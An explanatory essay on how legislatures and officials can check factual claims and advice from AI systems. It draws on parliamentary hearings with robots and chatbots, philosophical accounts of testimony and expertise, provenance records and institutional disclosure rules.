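# How to check what AI systems tell policymakers

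## How AI systems come to address policymakers

Legislators, ministers and their expert advisers depend on statements they cannot check themselves, from witnesses, written submissions and officials' briefings. Since about 2018, some of those statements have come from AI systems. A robot has appeared alongside witnesses at a House of Commons committee, state legislators in Pennsylvania have questioned a chatbot, and the governments of Albania and the United Arab Emirates have given AI systems formal roles alongside their ministers. Officials also receive AI-written text under human names. Parliaments and courts have long experience of judging witnesses and experts, but AI systems produce statements differently from either, so it helps to begin with how they do so.

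### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models. The model splits its input text, including the user's question, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. In the usual formula, the probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ is the token's score and *T*, the "temperature", is a number the operator chooses. The program draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

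If a model gives "March" a 60 per cent probability and "May" 30 per cent after the words "the minister resigned in", then over many runs about twice as many answers will have March as May, and both will read equally well. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to four to one, so the answers vary less, but they are no more likely to be right if March is the wrong month. The same question can also get different answers for reasons other than chance. Chatbot operators usually put their own instructions before the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation are part of the model's input, and some chatbots add pages from a web search. Companies also replace the underlying model from time to time without renaming the product.

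Fluent text can be false because training favours continuations that resemble what people write. A false sentence in the right register can be as likely as a true one, especially on subjects that few texts cover. No step in the procedure checks whether the sentence is true. Companies reduce errors with further training and by letting the model search for documents, but the model can still misreport a document it finds. Its confident tone is also learned from text, so it is little evidence of accuracy.

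AI testimony is a factual claim that an AI system produces and someone presents to a decision-maker to believe. AI advice is a recommendation that an AI system produces and someone presents to a decision-maker to act on. The submitter is the person or body that brings the claim or recommendation to the decision-maker's institution.

### Systems that appear in person

On 16 October 2018 the House of Commons Education Committee, in an inquiry into automation and skills, heard from Pepper, a humanoid robot made by the Japanese company SoftBank and kept at Middlesex University. *Pepper the robot will testify about AI in front of UK Parliament* (AI News, 2018) reported that the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, had told the education magazine Tes that the march of the robots perhaps meant robots should march to his committee too. Four days before the hearing, a committee spokesman confirmed that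 Pepper's answers were preprogrammed, according to Times Higher Education, so someone, presumably at Middlesex, had written each reply before any member asked a question.

The House of Commons Education Committee's transcript, *Fourth industrial revolution* (2018), records five exchanges with the robot Pepper. Halfon asked Pepper to introduce itself and to describe its role at the university. James Frith, a committee member, asked about the university's outreach, the place of humans in the new economy and the use of robots in classrooms. The reply about Pepper's role mostly described a research project on care for the elderly that used a different robot with different software. The reply on outreach, which mentioned 94 staff and students at a science exhibition, read like a university prospectus. The session with Pepper went smoothly, and Halfon called for applause.

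In his welcome, Halfon joked about *The Matrix* and described the session as a chance to showcase the work of Middlesex and of Pepper, but he did not mention the machine's status. Pepper is listed first among the panel's witnesses, and the catalogue entry for UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2018) also lists "Pepper, robot" as a witness. Someone who read only that list would not learn that one of the panel's five witnesses was reciting prepared text. Lucy Powell, another member, asked the students when she wanted to know more about working with the robot.

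The House of Lords took more care four years later. On 11 October 2022 its Communications and Digital Committee heard from Ai-Da, a painting robot with the face of a woman, and Aidan Meller, the art dealer who directs the project. Ai-Da's words came from a language model, which Meller did not name. He had asked for questions in advance because, he told members, the model gave better answers with more time than in a live exchange. Three members each asked the robot a question, according to the committee's transcript, *A creative future* (2022). They asked how it made art and how that differed from human work, what part technology would play in art in future, and what the limits of technology in art were. The answers were grammatical and rather general. When asked about the future, the robot replied that technology could be both a threat and an opportunity.

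The robot said "neutral networks" instead of "neural networks", and Meller had to reset it before the second question while the committee waited. *A robot ‘artist’ makes history by answering questions in British Parliament* (Prakash, 2022) relays a Guardian report that Ai-Da read out typing errors from a prepared script. That would explain the wrong term, and it would also mean that a person may have retyped or edited the model's text before it reached the committee, a step that nobody described to members.

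The chair, Baroness Stowell, told Meller at the start that the robot "is providing evidence but is not a witness in its own right" and that he, as its creator, was ultimately responsible for its statements. A footnote to the transcript calls Ai-Da a "proxy witness" for him. Of the three hearings, only this one has a clear ruling on record, but members' questions soon showed the ruling's limits. Baroness Featherstone asked Meller whether he was the puppet master. He replied that he would love to say yes, but the data behind the machine could be as large as the internet. Lord Foster wondered whether Meller and the robot disagreed, since Ai-Da had described artists using technology while Meller credited the machine with creativity of its own. The term "proxy" fits poorly if Meller did not control the robot's words and may not have shared its view. Baroness Bull asked whether the reply she had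 heard was a standard one. Meller answered that the responses were becoming more remarkable, which did not settle whether the robot would have given the same reply again. Lord Young had a question for the robot about empathy but put it to Meller, who answered that Ai-Da "does not understand, full stop".

On 7 February 2024, twelve members of the Pennsylvania House Republican Policy Committee sat facing an open laptop with a cardboard name card beside it, and the chair, Joshua Kail, announced that ChatGPT had the floor. *Pa. GOP lawmakers hear from ChatGTP as they consider laws* (Wilson, 2024) reports that Griffin Caruso, a research assistant to the committee, typed to the chatbot that it was testifying before Republican lawmakers, asked it to introduce itself and read its responses aloud. The replies were therefore generated during the hearing, unlike those given to the two London committees.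 But Caruso's introduction was part of the model's input, and a model may answer differently when its input includes the audience's party.

*Artificial Intelligence Testifies at Pennsylvania House Hearing* (Government Technology, 2024) reports that when ChatGPT was asked how the state could attract manufacturing jobs, its suggestions included grants, vocational training and support for research. On regulation, it recommended comprehensive frameworks with guidelines on privacy, transparency, accountability and fairness. It would not explain how to steal someone's identity, and it gave no definite answer on who would win the Super Bowl. One member asked what percentage of American jobs would involve AI in five years. ChatGPT cited estimates of a different quantity, the share of jobs that AI would significantly affect, which it put at 20 to 40 per cent. Neither Wilson nor Government Technology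 reports a source for the figure.

The laptop did not fail as Ai-Da had, and Kail does not rule on the status of his witness in either account. He asked the human experts whether a ChatGPT from Galileo's time would have stated that the earth is flat. Scholars of that time knew it was round, but the question is still a good one. Madison Gooch, a vice president at IBM, answered that a model reflects its training data, so one trained on flat-earth data might well give a flat-earth answer.

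The three sessions must have looked much alike from the public seats, with a member asking and a machine replying, and nobody could have told by listening that the replies were produced in different ways. In 2018 the machine recited a script written by a person. In 2022 it read out text that a model had produced earlier, and in 2024 a clerk at a keyboard obtained the text during the session.

### AI text inside human work

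People at a hearing can see when an AI system is speaking, but a member's question, a written submission or a consultant's report carries a human name whether or not a chatbot drafted it. In an early case, Kazuma Nakatani, an opposition member of Japan's lower house, was open about using one. In March 2023 he asked ChatGPT what it would ask the prime minister if it were a member of the house, and he used the output to write questions on a Covid-19 bill (TIME, 2023). In one of them, he asked the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, whether he thought he had listened enough to local government and health-care workers. Kishida replied from a text that officials had helped to prepare.

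Nakatani told the chamber what he had done. If he hadn't, the wording of his question would hardly have revealed it, since any opposition member might ask the same thing. His case was also mild, because a question asserts much less than a submission. A submission's author may have used a chatbot to correct the grammar, draft a section or write the whole text, and may have checked every line or none. The name on the cover shows only who submitted it. Some authors' use of a chatbot was noticed only because they cited works that do not exist or that were credited to the wrong author.

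### Systems as standing advisers

Some governments have gone beyond one-off appearances by AI systems and made them a regular part of their work. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. In April 2026 he added artificial intelligence to the name of the ministerial council that reviews policies and laws before they reach the cabinet. The change was part of a plan to move half of government work to agentic AI within two years, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026), a report from the state news agency, WAM. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy.

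On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026) describes 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact, review practice in other countries, make recommendations, and follow up decisions with ministers around the clock. It is unclear whether the Advisor is the advisory member of the 2025 plan under a new name. The cabinet also approved a system for issuing decisions with the support of agentic AI and the Advisor, within what Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) calls a governed framework. This second approval may matter more, because it brings AI closer to the decision.

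Emirati specialists in a national training programme said that the Advisor would not replace human judgement. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, added in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) that its growing role should come with clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. All of these accounts come from the state agency or pass on the government's announcement, and they describe what the Advisor is for. Nobody outside the government can yet judge how good its recommendations are or how often ministers overrule them.

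In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, as a minister. He said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them entirely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek report from the time, notes that the government had given no details of human oversight or of the risk that someone could manipulate the system. At the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, Rama still called Diella a minister but described the arrangement more modestly. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the assembly that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that behind every decision that affects the public there must remain a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer. That principle is hard to reconcile with a machine that awards tenders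 by itself, though it is not clear that Diella has ever decided one.

Diella uses the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha, who has sued the government for one million euros. Bisha had agreed to their use for the portal's assistant but says she never agreed to their use for a minister, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). By March 2026, a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had let the case proceed. Bisha complains that strangers in the street now take her for a member of the government.

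Heads of government also consult chatbots without any announcement or formal system. Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and its French competitor Le Chat for a second opinion. In such cases the leader both asks the question and reads the answer, and outsiders may never learn what he asked. In March 2025, though, the magazine New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the ChatGPT record of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

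### Five questions for any check

The answers that Caruso read out in Harrisburg raise every question that a check on such a statement has to settle.

1. Where did the statement come from? Somebody would need to know which version of ChatGPT was running, what exactly Caruso typed and whether he read out the whole reply.
2. Are its facts true? Estimates of 20 to 40 per cent may or may not exist in the literature, and those that exist may measure something other than what the member asked about.
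3. Is its recommendation sound? Grants and vocational training could be good ways to attract factories, but a list can leave out a better option or suit the known leanings of the people in the room.
4. Is the system a reliable source on this kind of matter? One good answer about jobs reveals little about how often such answers are right.
5. Who answers for it? Caruso typed, Kail gave the machine the floor and OpenAI built it, and if the figure proved wrong each of them could point to the other two.

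Answering one question does not answer the next. The range could be accurate even if nobody can establish which model produced it, and a complete log of the session could accurately record a false number.

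## Whether an AI statement is testimony, an instrument reading or advice

What an institution has to check in an AI statement depends on whether it treats the statement as testimony, an instrument reading or advice. When Caruso read out that AI would significantly affect 20 to 40 per cent of jobs, the Pennsylvania members could have taken the figure as a witness's claim, in which case they needed to ask who vouched for it and what that person knew. If it was more like an instrument reading, they needed to know how often the instrument was right on questions of this kind. If the reply had also recommended state money for retraining, they would have needed to check whether retraining was the best use of the money, which even a correct figure would not have shown.

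The term "AI testimony" describes only how a claim reaches a decision-maker, so it does not settle how to classify the claim. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can testify, and much of the disagreement is about why anyone is entitled to believe a speaker.

### Testimony as a speaker's assurance

On one view, testimony is a statement that the speaker vouches for. Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. A detective who finds a suspect's diary may believe an entry because it fits the other evidence, without taking the suspect's word for it. Moran argues that telling someone something does more than supply evidence, because the speaker openly takes responsibility for its truth, and that gives the listener a reason to believe it.

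Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, makes a similar case. Suppose a woman tells a man that it is noon, and he plainly needs to know. He slights her if he gives her word no weight, but an eavesdropper who ignores it does not. Hinchman explains that telling is an invitation to trust, which the man has refused and the eavesdropper never received. The invitation offers the man a reason to believe her, though that reason can fail, for instance if he knows that her watch runs fast. By offering it, she also becomes answerable to him. If someone later challenges him about the time, he can demand her grounds and, if she has none, blame her for misleading him.

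*Can Conversational AIs Testify?* (Faria, 2024) summarises the orthodox argument against machine testimony, which holds that a testifier must believe the claim, intend to testify and be responsible. One version of the argument rests on assurance alone.

1. Testimony gives a listener a reason to believe because the speaker takes responsibility for the claim.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can take responsibility.
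3. Nobody can hold a language model responsible for what it produces.
4. A language model therefore cannot testify.

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) cites the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in support of the third premise. Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the computer, but never the computer itself.

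The best objection to the assurance view comes from ordinary cases such as recorded train announcements. Elizabeth Fricker, another philosopher whom Freiman discusses, calls these "fake testimony", yet she accepts that a passenger who finds out that the voice is automated keeps her grounds for believing it. If so, those grounds did not depend on anybody's assurance. A defender of the assurance view can reply that the passenger has evidence, because announcements are usually right, and that evidence is a different kind of reason from somebody's word. This seems correct, but it means that a machine's statement can be well worth believing. Since a machine's statement still leaves nobody to go back to, a committee that accepts the assurance view should look for a person willing to adopt the claim. It should then find out whether that person knows enough to defend the claim, because a willing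 witness can still be wrong.

### Testimony as reliable words

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that testimony gives knowledge because the person giving it is reliable as a speaker, whether or not she is reliable as a believer (Zimmerman 2008, reviewing Lackey's *Learning from Words*). One of Lackey's examples, which Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* also describes, is Stella, a devout Christian schoolteacher who thinks evolution is false but teaches it accurately because she considers that her duty. Her pupils learn true biology from her even though she doesn't believe it. The argument extends to machines in four steps.

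1. A listener can gain knowledge from a statement that the speaker does not believe.
2. What matters is therefore whether the speaker's statements are reliable.
3. A machine's statements can be reliable although the machine believes nothing.
4. A listener can therefore gain knowledge from a machine's statements much as she does from a person's.

Lackey's definition, which Freiman quotes, counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey information or if others reasonably take it to do so. A chatbot's answer might meet the second condition, but Lackey also reserves testimony for persons, who have intentions, desires and goals.

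Freiman agrees that machines have no intentions and that nobody can properly blame or trust them as they would a person. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state or imply a proposition. An AI system must generate it and an algorithm deliver it, with no other human directly involved. The listener must experience it much as she would the same statement from a human. For the listener to gain knowledge, the proposition must also be true. The definition doesn't require the system to be reliable, so taken literally it would count a lucky guess as a source of knowledge. Anyone who thinks reliability justifies belief would have to add that condition.

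The main difficulty with the argument is that a chatbot has no single level of reliability. Stella's lessons are accurate because she prepares them from reliable sources. A chatbot may do well on common subjects and badly on obscure ones, yet its answers to both may sound equally confident. Suppose it answers 95 per cent of common questions correctly but only half of those about local statistics, and testers ask eight common questions for every local one. Its overall score is (8 × 95 + 50)/9, or 90 per cent. A legislator who relies on that score when she asks about employment in her own county will trust the answer too much, because it has only a 50 per cent chance of being correct.

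Human experts are uneven too. A labour economist may know little about trade law, so committees ask her about labour economics. They can likewise ask an AI system only the kinds of question it answers reliably, so its unevenness is not a decisive objection. But a general claim that the system is accurate is not enough. The submitter has to give the committee an error rate for the kind of question it is asking.

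### Output as an instrument reading

Faria describes an orthodox view on which people can learn from chatbots at most as they learn from a thermometer. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) recommends a similar comparison to policymakers, likening a language model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of the correct number. That is a large qualification, since people rely on calculators because the number is correct.

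1. A reading gives someone a reason to believe when tests have shown that the instrument's readings match the quantity it measures.
2. Such tests compare readings with known values, and their results hold only for similar conditions of use.
3. A language model is a device whose output depends on its training, its settings and its input.
4. People therefore have reason to believe its output only where someone has validated it for that use.

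An obvious objection to treating a chatbot's answer as an instrument reading is that a thermometer measures one quantity, while a chatbot answers any question. A technician can check a thermometer in melting ice, in boiling water and at a few points between, then assume that the rest of the scale is accurate. Questions about factory jobs and Galileo don't lie on a common scale, so checking a chatbot's answers to them doesn't support a similar assumption about its other answers. Freiman adds that philosophers' accounts of knowledge from instruments deal with signs and indicators, whereas a chatbot produces claims in ordinary language.

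Someone who favours the instrument view can reply by limiting it to narrow, repeated tasks, which can be tested in advance. Freiman mentions Helen, a virtual assistant that answered questions about Covid-19. It reported that health services had given 2,414,347,324 vaccine doses as of 21 June 2021, a figure it took from the World Health Organization's dashboard. Because these answers concern one quantity from one source, a tester could compare them with the dashboard on fifty different dates. A clerk could also validate a language model that sorts submissions into those for and against a bill, by sorting a sample by hand and counting disagreements. Such tests give little support to open questioning like that in Harrisburg, where nobody could have validated the chatbot in advance for whatever a member might ask next.

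### Why the safeguards for human witnesses do not fit

Courts have faced a version of this problem for decades, because machines such as breath-alcohol testers produce evidence against defendants. *Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) begins with the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom American officers arrested near the Mexican border in 2003. He insisted that he had been on the Mexican side. The prosecution relied on a Google Earth map on which the program had placed a digital tack north of the border, at the coordinates from an officer's GPS device. He objected that the tack was hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered as true. The appeals court agreed that a tack placed by a person would have been "classic hearsay", but it admitted the program's tack because a mechanical process had produced it, making it similar to physical evidence.

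Roth thinks this puts machine evidence in the wrong category. Jurors can examine a knife and draw their own conclusions, but they cannot tell from a tack on a map whether the program put it in the right place. They have to rely on the source, as they do with a witness. Yet the oath, face-to-face confrontation and cross-examination were designed for the failings of human speakers: insincerity, ambiguity, bad memory and misperception. An oath has no effect on a machine, and machines have what Roth calls "black box dangers". Their designers can build in a falsehood, as Volkswagen's engineers did with software that gave misleading emissions results during tests. Their output can be unclear, or they can analyse correct data wrongly.

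Roth's example of unclear output applies directly to chatbots. An eyewitness who is "damn sure" may mean about 80 per cent sure while the jury hears 99, and cross-examination can reveal the difference. A machine that reports a "most likely" cause of death can be misunderstood in the same way, but nobody can cross-examine it. A member can now ask a chatbot how sure it is, but the model produces that reply in the same way as the original answer. A stated confidence of 80 per cent is meaningful only if about 80 per cent of the claims to which the model attaches that figure turn out to be true.

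Calling the programmer to testify does not solve the problem either. Roth argues that someone who designs a machine to report events has not witnessed those events. In a case about a blood test, an appeals court noted that the technicians could not say independently whether the blood contained drugs, because they could only refer to the machine's data. Machine learning makes programmers even less able to vouch for a result, since they often cannot predict what their systems will produce. Roth thinks programmers share some responsibility for a machine's claim, much as a doctoral supervisor does for a former student's expert opinion, but are not the source of the claim. She also warns about human experts who recite a machine's results as "mere scriveners", because questioning them in court gives the impression of scrutiny while the machine goes largely unexamined.

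Roth asks whether testing a machine's credibility would help a court reach accurate decisions. Where it would, she wants safeguards designed for machines, such as access to the software before trial. She does not make this depend on whether machines think. A committee can likewise ask how a chatbot's answer could be wrong, and which check would reveal each kind of error, without first deciding whether the chatbot is a witness.

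### How a novice can judge an expert

Committee members usually cannot judge an expert's claims directly. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five sources of evidence, some of which a committee has for an AI system.

1. **The arguments that the experts offer.** A committee can have as many of these as it likes, because a chatbot will argue either side on request. Goldman suggests that a novice who cannot follow the arguments may still notice which expert rebuts the other better, though he cautions that polish can come from coaching. With a language model polish is worth even less, since training produces it whether or not the claim is true.
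2. **Agreement from other experts.** A clerk can put the question to several models in minutes, but Goldman stresses that agreement counts only so far as the others judge independently. On hearing a second opinion, a novice should multiply the odds that the claim is true by P(agree | true)/P(agree | false). If a second model agrees 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 30 per cent when it is false, its agreement triples the odds. If both models learned the same mistake from the same texts, the second may agree 90 per cent of the time either way, and then its agreement adds nothing.
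3. **Appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including credentials.** A chatbot has no degree or professional registration. The nearest substitute is a published evaluation, which helps if it covered the same version of the model and similar questions.
4. **Interests and biases.** Here the committee has part of what it needs. It can find out which company built the system and who submitted the answer, and it can ask what each stands to gain. It usually cannot see the company's hidden instructions, and it sees the submitter's prompt only if the submitter hands it over.
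5. **Track record.** Goldman points out that a novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether it happens. Machines have an advantage here, because a tester can put a thousand old questions with known answers to a model in an afternoon, which no human expert would tolerate. But the record belongs to one version of the model, and a good score may only mean that the answers were in its training text.

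A human expert's credentials and reputation are often the easiest evidence for a committee to obtain. For an AI system, the best evidence is probably a track record, but somebody has to test the system to produce one. Choosing fair test questions takes some knowledge of the subject, so the committee would still depend on a human expert, though for a smaller job.

### What advice adds

A recommendation contains factual claims, but it also depends on which options the adviser considered and on what the adviser values. For example, a chatbot comparing two ways for a state to attract factories might estimate that grants would bring 1,000 jobs within two years, and that vocational training would bring 800 jobs over six years, most of them for current residents. Even if both estimates are correct, a legislator who cares most about the next two years will prefer grants, while one who cares most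 about current residents will prefer training. Faster building permits might bring more jobs than either, but checking the figures for grants and training would not reveal that.

In decision theory, the best option has the highest Σ *p*(*o*|*a*) × *v*(*o*), where *p*(*o*|*a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the state chooses option *a*, *v*(*o*) is how good that outcome would be, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Checking facts can correct the probabilities, but it cannot supply the values *v* or add an option that nobody listed. The values and options in a chatbot's answer come from the training text, the company's later adjustments and the wording of the prompt, and the answer may not mention them. A factual error does not always spoil the advice. If grants would really bring 950 jobs, the member who wants jobs soon should still choose grants.

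The instrument view fits advice poorly, because there is no known value to test a recommendation against. A government could follow the recommendation and watch what happens, but the outcome would not show whether another option would have done better or whether the adviser was pursuing the right goal. Fourie and colleagues run into this difficulty when they compare a language model to a calculator, because they also assume that no part of handling policy information is neutral, and a calculator does not choose which sum to do. Their accountability principle, that a specific person answers for each decision a model contributed to, suits advice better than the calculator comparison does. The assurance view is also strongest for advice, since a minister can state the values behind a choice and defend them to the people it affects.

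Some AI answers are almost entirely advice. When ChatGPT recommended comprehensive frameworks for AI regulation to the Pennsylvania members, it gave them hardly any facts to check. A fact-checker could have found no errors in the answer, and the committee would still not have known whether such frameworks were a good idea.

### Three cases

Pepper, the scripted robot of 2018, is the easiest of the three to classify. Roth treats a machine that passes on a person's words as a conduit for that person. Freiman doesn't count such cases as AI-testimony because no AI system generated the content, and he compares them to a defibrillator that instructs its user to attach the pads. A supporter of the assurance view would say that if anyone testified, it was the person who wrote the script. Validating the robot as an instrument would show only that its playback worked. On every view, the committee should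 have asked who wrote the script and questioned that person in the usual way.

The views differ on the live chatbot in Harrisburg. Under the assurance view, no witness backed its job figure, because as far as the press accounts show, Caruso read the replies aloud without vouching for them. Those who look to reliability would want the chatbot's error rate on labour-market forecasts, and those who see an instrument would ask whether anyone had validated it for that purpose. Under Freiman's definition, oddly, Caruso received AI-testimony at the keyboard but the members did not, because a human was directly involved in delivering the same words to them. This distinction may matter to a theory of testimony, but it should matter little to a committee, which has to make the same checks whether a clerk or a speech program reads out the text. Ai-Da's session raises the same issue if someone retyped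 the model's answers first.

The hardest case for a committee is a human witness who reads out AI text as his own. On the assurance view, he testifies in the full sense because he invites the members to trust him. On Hinchman's account, he is to blame for misleading them if he cannot give grounds when they ask. In terms of reliability, he resembles Stella if the text is accurate, except that she took care to find reliable sources and he may have no idea how reliable his is. The members will weigh his degrees, his employer and his past evidence, and they could apply all of Goldman's tests without learning that they are examining the wrong source. Fourie and colleagues would not call him a plagiarist, because they do not regard a model as an author, but they would expect him to disclose that he used one, and in more detail the more it contributed to the substance.

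If a witness has checked every claim and can defend it, the evidence is his, and it matters much less that a machine drafted it. If he has only read the draft through, he is one of Roth's scriveners. A member can start to find out which by asking him where a particular figure came from.

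## Establishing where a statement came from

When a witness says that a figure came from ChatGPT, the member still needs to know which model produced it, under what conditions, and whether the model gave other answers that the witness left out. A provenance record logs this information.

### What a provenance record holds

| Item | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The company has replaced the model under the same product name, so nobody can repeat the run, and published error rates may belong to a different model |
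| Date and time | The answer rests on figures or web pages that have changed since |
| Visible instructions: the whole prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation | A leading question, or a remark about the audience, shaped the answer |
| Hidden instructions from the chatbot's operator | The operator steered the answer without the committee's knowledge |
| Documents retrieved, with copies | Nobody can tell whether the model misreported a good source or repeated a bad one |
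| Number of runs, with every answer | The submitter kept an unusual answer and threw away the usual one |
| Who chose the published answer | Someone with a stake in the result made the choice, and the committee cannot ask why |
| Human edits | The committee credits the machine with a person's words, or the person with the machine's |

Most of this is easy to keep, since a submitter can copy the prompt, the date and the answers from the screen. Hidden instructions are harder to record, because members of the public can usually note only that they probably exist. But a trade association that builds its own chatbot on a company's model writes some of the hidden instructions itself. If it told the chatbot to stress the benefits of lower energy taxes, a neutral question would get a slanted answer, and the visible prompt would not show why.

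Dated drafts also help when something goes wrong. Drilldown Reports used AI in its research and cited a work that does not exist in a submission to an Australian inquiry into family violence and suicide. The firm blamed human error in uploading the correct document, according to *Il Parlamento australiano è invaso da studi inventati dall'IA* (2026), the Italian news agency AGI's account of a Guardian Australia investigation. A committee that had the dated drafts could check that explanation.

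### One answer out of ten

Leaving out the number of runs can mislead a committee even when everything else in the record is true. Suppose a trade association asks a chatbot ten times, each time in a new conversation, whether a factory grant would create jobs. It gets eight answers that the grant would mostly pay firms for hiring they had already planned, and two that it would create jobs. The association submits one of the two, quoted word for word, with the correct model, date and prompt. The committee takes this as the model's typical answer, although the model usually gives the opposite one.

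If the model says yes on one run in five, a submitter who wants a yes and runs it ten times has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one. Suppose another model says yes on four runs in five. On a single run, a yes is four times as likely from the second model (0.8/0.2), so it is fairly good evidence of what the model usually says. When the submitter can pick from ten runs, a yes is almost certain from the second model and 89 per cent likely from the first. The ratio falls to about 1.12, and the committee learns almost nothing from seeing a yes.

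A committee's staff can test for this by running the same prompt ten times themselves. If the model really answered yes on 80 per cent of runs, they would get two or fewer yeses less than once in ten thousand such tests. They need the exact prompt and the same version of the model, and companies withdraw old versions. The test also won't catch a submitter who tried ten wordings and kept the one that reliably gives a yes, because the staff would get a yes too. Only the discarded wordings would reveal the selection, so the record should count them as runs.

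### Automatic logs

A record that the submitter writes afterwards depends on memory and honesty, so some engineers would rather have software keep it. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) propose software that does this for organisations that use language models to apply their own policies. It logs the passages the model retrieved, the versions in use, the times, and hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the code, so an auditor can later check that a stored document is the one the model used.

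The researchers tested the system with a small language model on 600 questions about simplified or invented policies. In each case, the policy forbade something, allowed it on conditions, or required human review. With the audit step, the log had every required field, and every citation pointed to a passage the system had retrieved. Yet only 53.8 per cent of the decisions were right, against 53.3 per cent without the audit step. A program that always answered "needs review" would have scored 45 per cent, since that was the right answer to 272 of the questions.

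A larger model would probably do better. But the researchers had studied errors on these same questions while building the system, which may have raised its score, and a single expert set the reference answers. Either way, a complete log did not prevent wrong answers.

One version of the system added a program of fixed rules that could overrule the model. The program changed the decision on 401 of the 600 questions, correcting 181 wrong decisions and making 137 right ones wrong. Someone who saw only the model's name in the log would attribute the program's decisions to the model. A provenance record should therefore list any software or person that altered the answer.

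Automatic logging does not solve the problem of discarded runs either. A submitter can try a question nine times on his phone, then ask it once on the logged system in the wording that worked. The log's timestamps and hashes would all be genuine, but it would not include the earlier attempts.

### What institutions ask submitters to declare

The full provenance record is a proposal, and the declarations that public bodies request are much shorter. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in submissions*, from South Oxfordshire District Council in England, applies to complaints, applications, letters and representations to the council. It asks people who have used AI to "Declare that AI has been used in preparing any part of the document", review the content and accept full responsibility for it. The suggested declaration also confirms that the text reflects the submitter's own "circumstances,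 views, and intentions", but does not cover which tool they used or what they used it for. The council may ask for evidence if something looks wrong, but it mentions no penalty for failing to declare.

The Parliament of Australia's *Making a submission to a committee inquiry*, the general guidance for the House of Representatives, had no rule on AI in November 2025. The House did have what it called strict rules on form and content. Submitters had to write solely for the inquiry and give a name, a postal or email address and a contact number. The Senate's online checklist in April 2026 covered the terms of reference, a summary, contact details and confidentiality but had no question about AI, though the Senate may give advice on AI elsewhere.

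*Using AI for submissions to the Royal Commission*, an Australian legal-assistance fact sheet from the Royal Commission into Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, allows people to use AI to organise their material or improve their language, but says "the experiences recorded in your submission must be your own". For people describing what happened to them, this is a better rule than a bare declaration because it separates help with the writing from inventing the content.

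British parliamentary guidance has also focused on the person giving evidence. The Senedd's *Guide to written evidence* (2024) asks people writing to committees of the Welsh Parliament to say whether they are responding in a professional or personal capacity. The House of Commons published an edition of its guidance for select committee witnesses in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

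Members of Parliament face the same uncertainty about the answers ministers send them. In February 2026 Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House of Lords, said that the government does not collect data on how many answers to written questions officials research or draft with AI, and that there was no specific cross-government guidance on such questions (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026). A year earlier the science department had said that it had no specific policy, but that its staff had AI tools for drafting and that policy officials reviewed every response (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). Such review may well catch errors, but it does not tell the member who receives an answer whether a model drafted it. When a member asked in June 2026 about AI in the drafting of advice to ministers, the minister Ian Murray pointed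 to a Data and AI Ethics Framework with a self-assessment for government teams (Parallel Parliament, *Ministers*, 2026).

### Declaring all use or declaring the AI's role

South Oxfordshire's approach, under which people declare any use of AI, has the advantage of being simple. People don't have to judge whether their use was important enough to mention, and they can't justify leaving it out by saying that the chatbot only helped a little.

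A declaration of AI use becomes less informative as more people make it. The Senate suggests that people who cannot write a submission dictate one to a phone or computer, and many dictation programs now use AI. If 800 of 1,000 submitters tick the box, some because they used dictation and others because a chatbot wrote the whole text, the declarations barely help staff find the chatbot-written submissions. Honest submitters may also suffer if members give less weight to declared submissions, which would encourage others not to declare.

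Fourie and colleagues want fuller disclosure when AI helps with substance than when it helps with language. They base the duty to disclose on legitimacy, arguing that people affected by a policy need to be able to understand how its authors drafted it. They end their own paper with an example, disclosing that a language model helped them collect and synthesise sources, criticised key parts of the text, drafted a summary table and assisted with the final edit. They state that the argument is theirs and that they verified all factual claims and sources.

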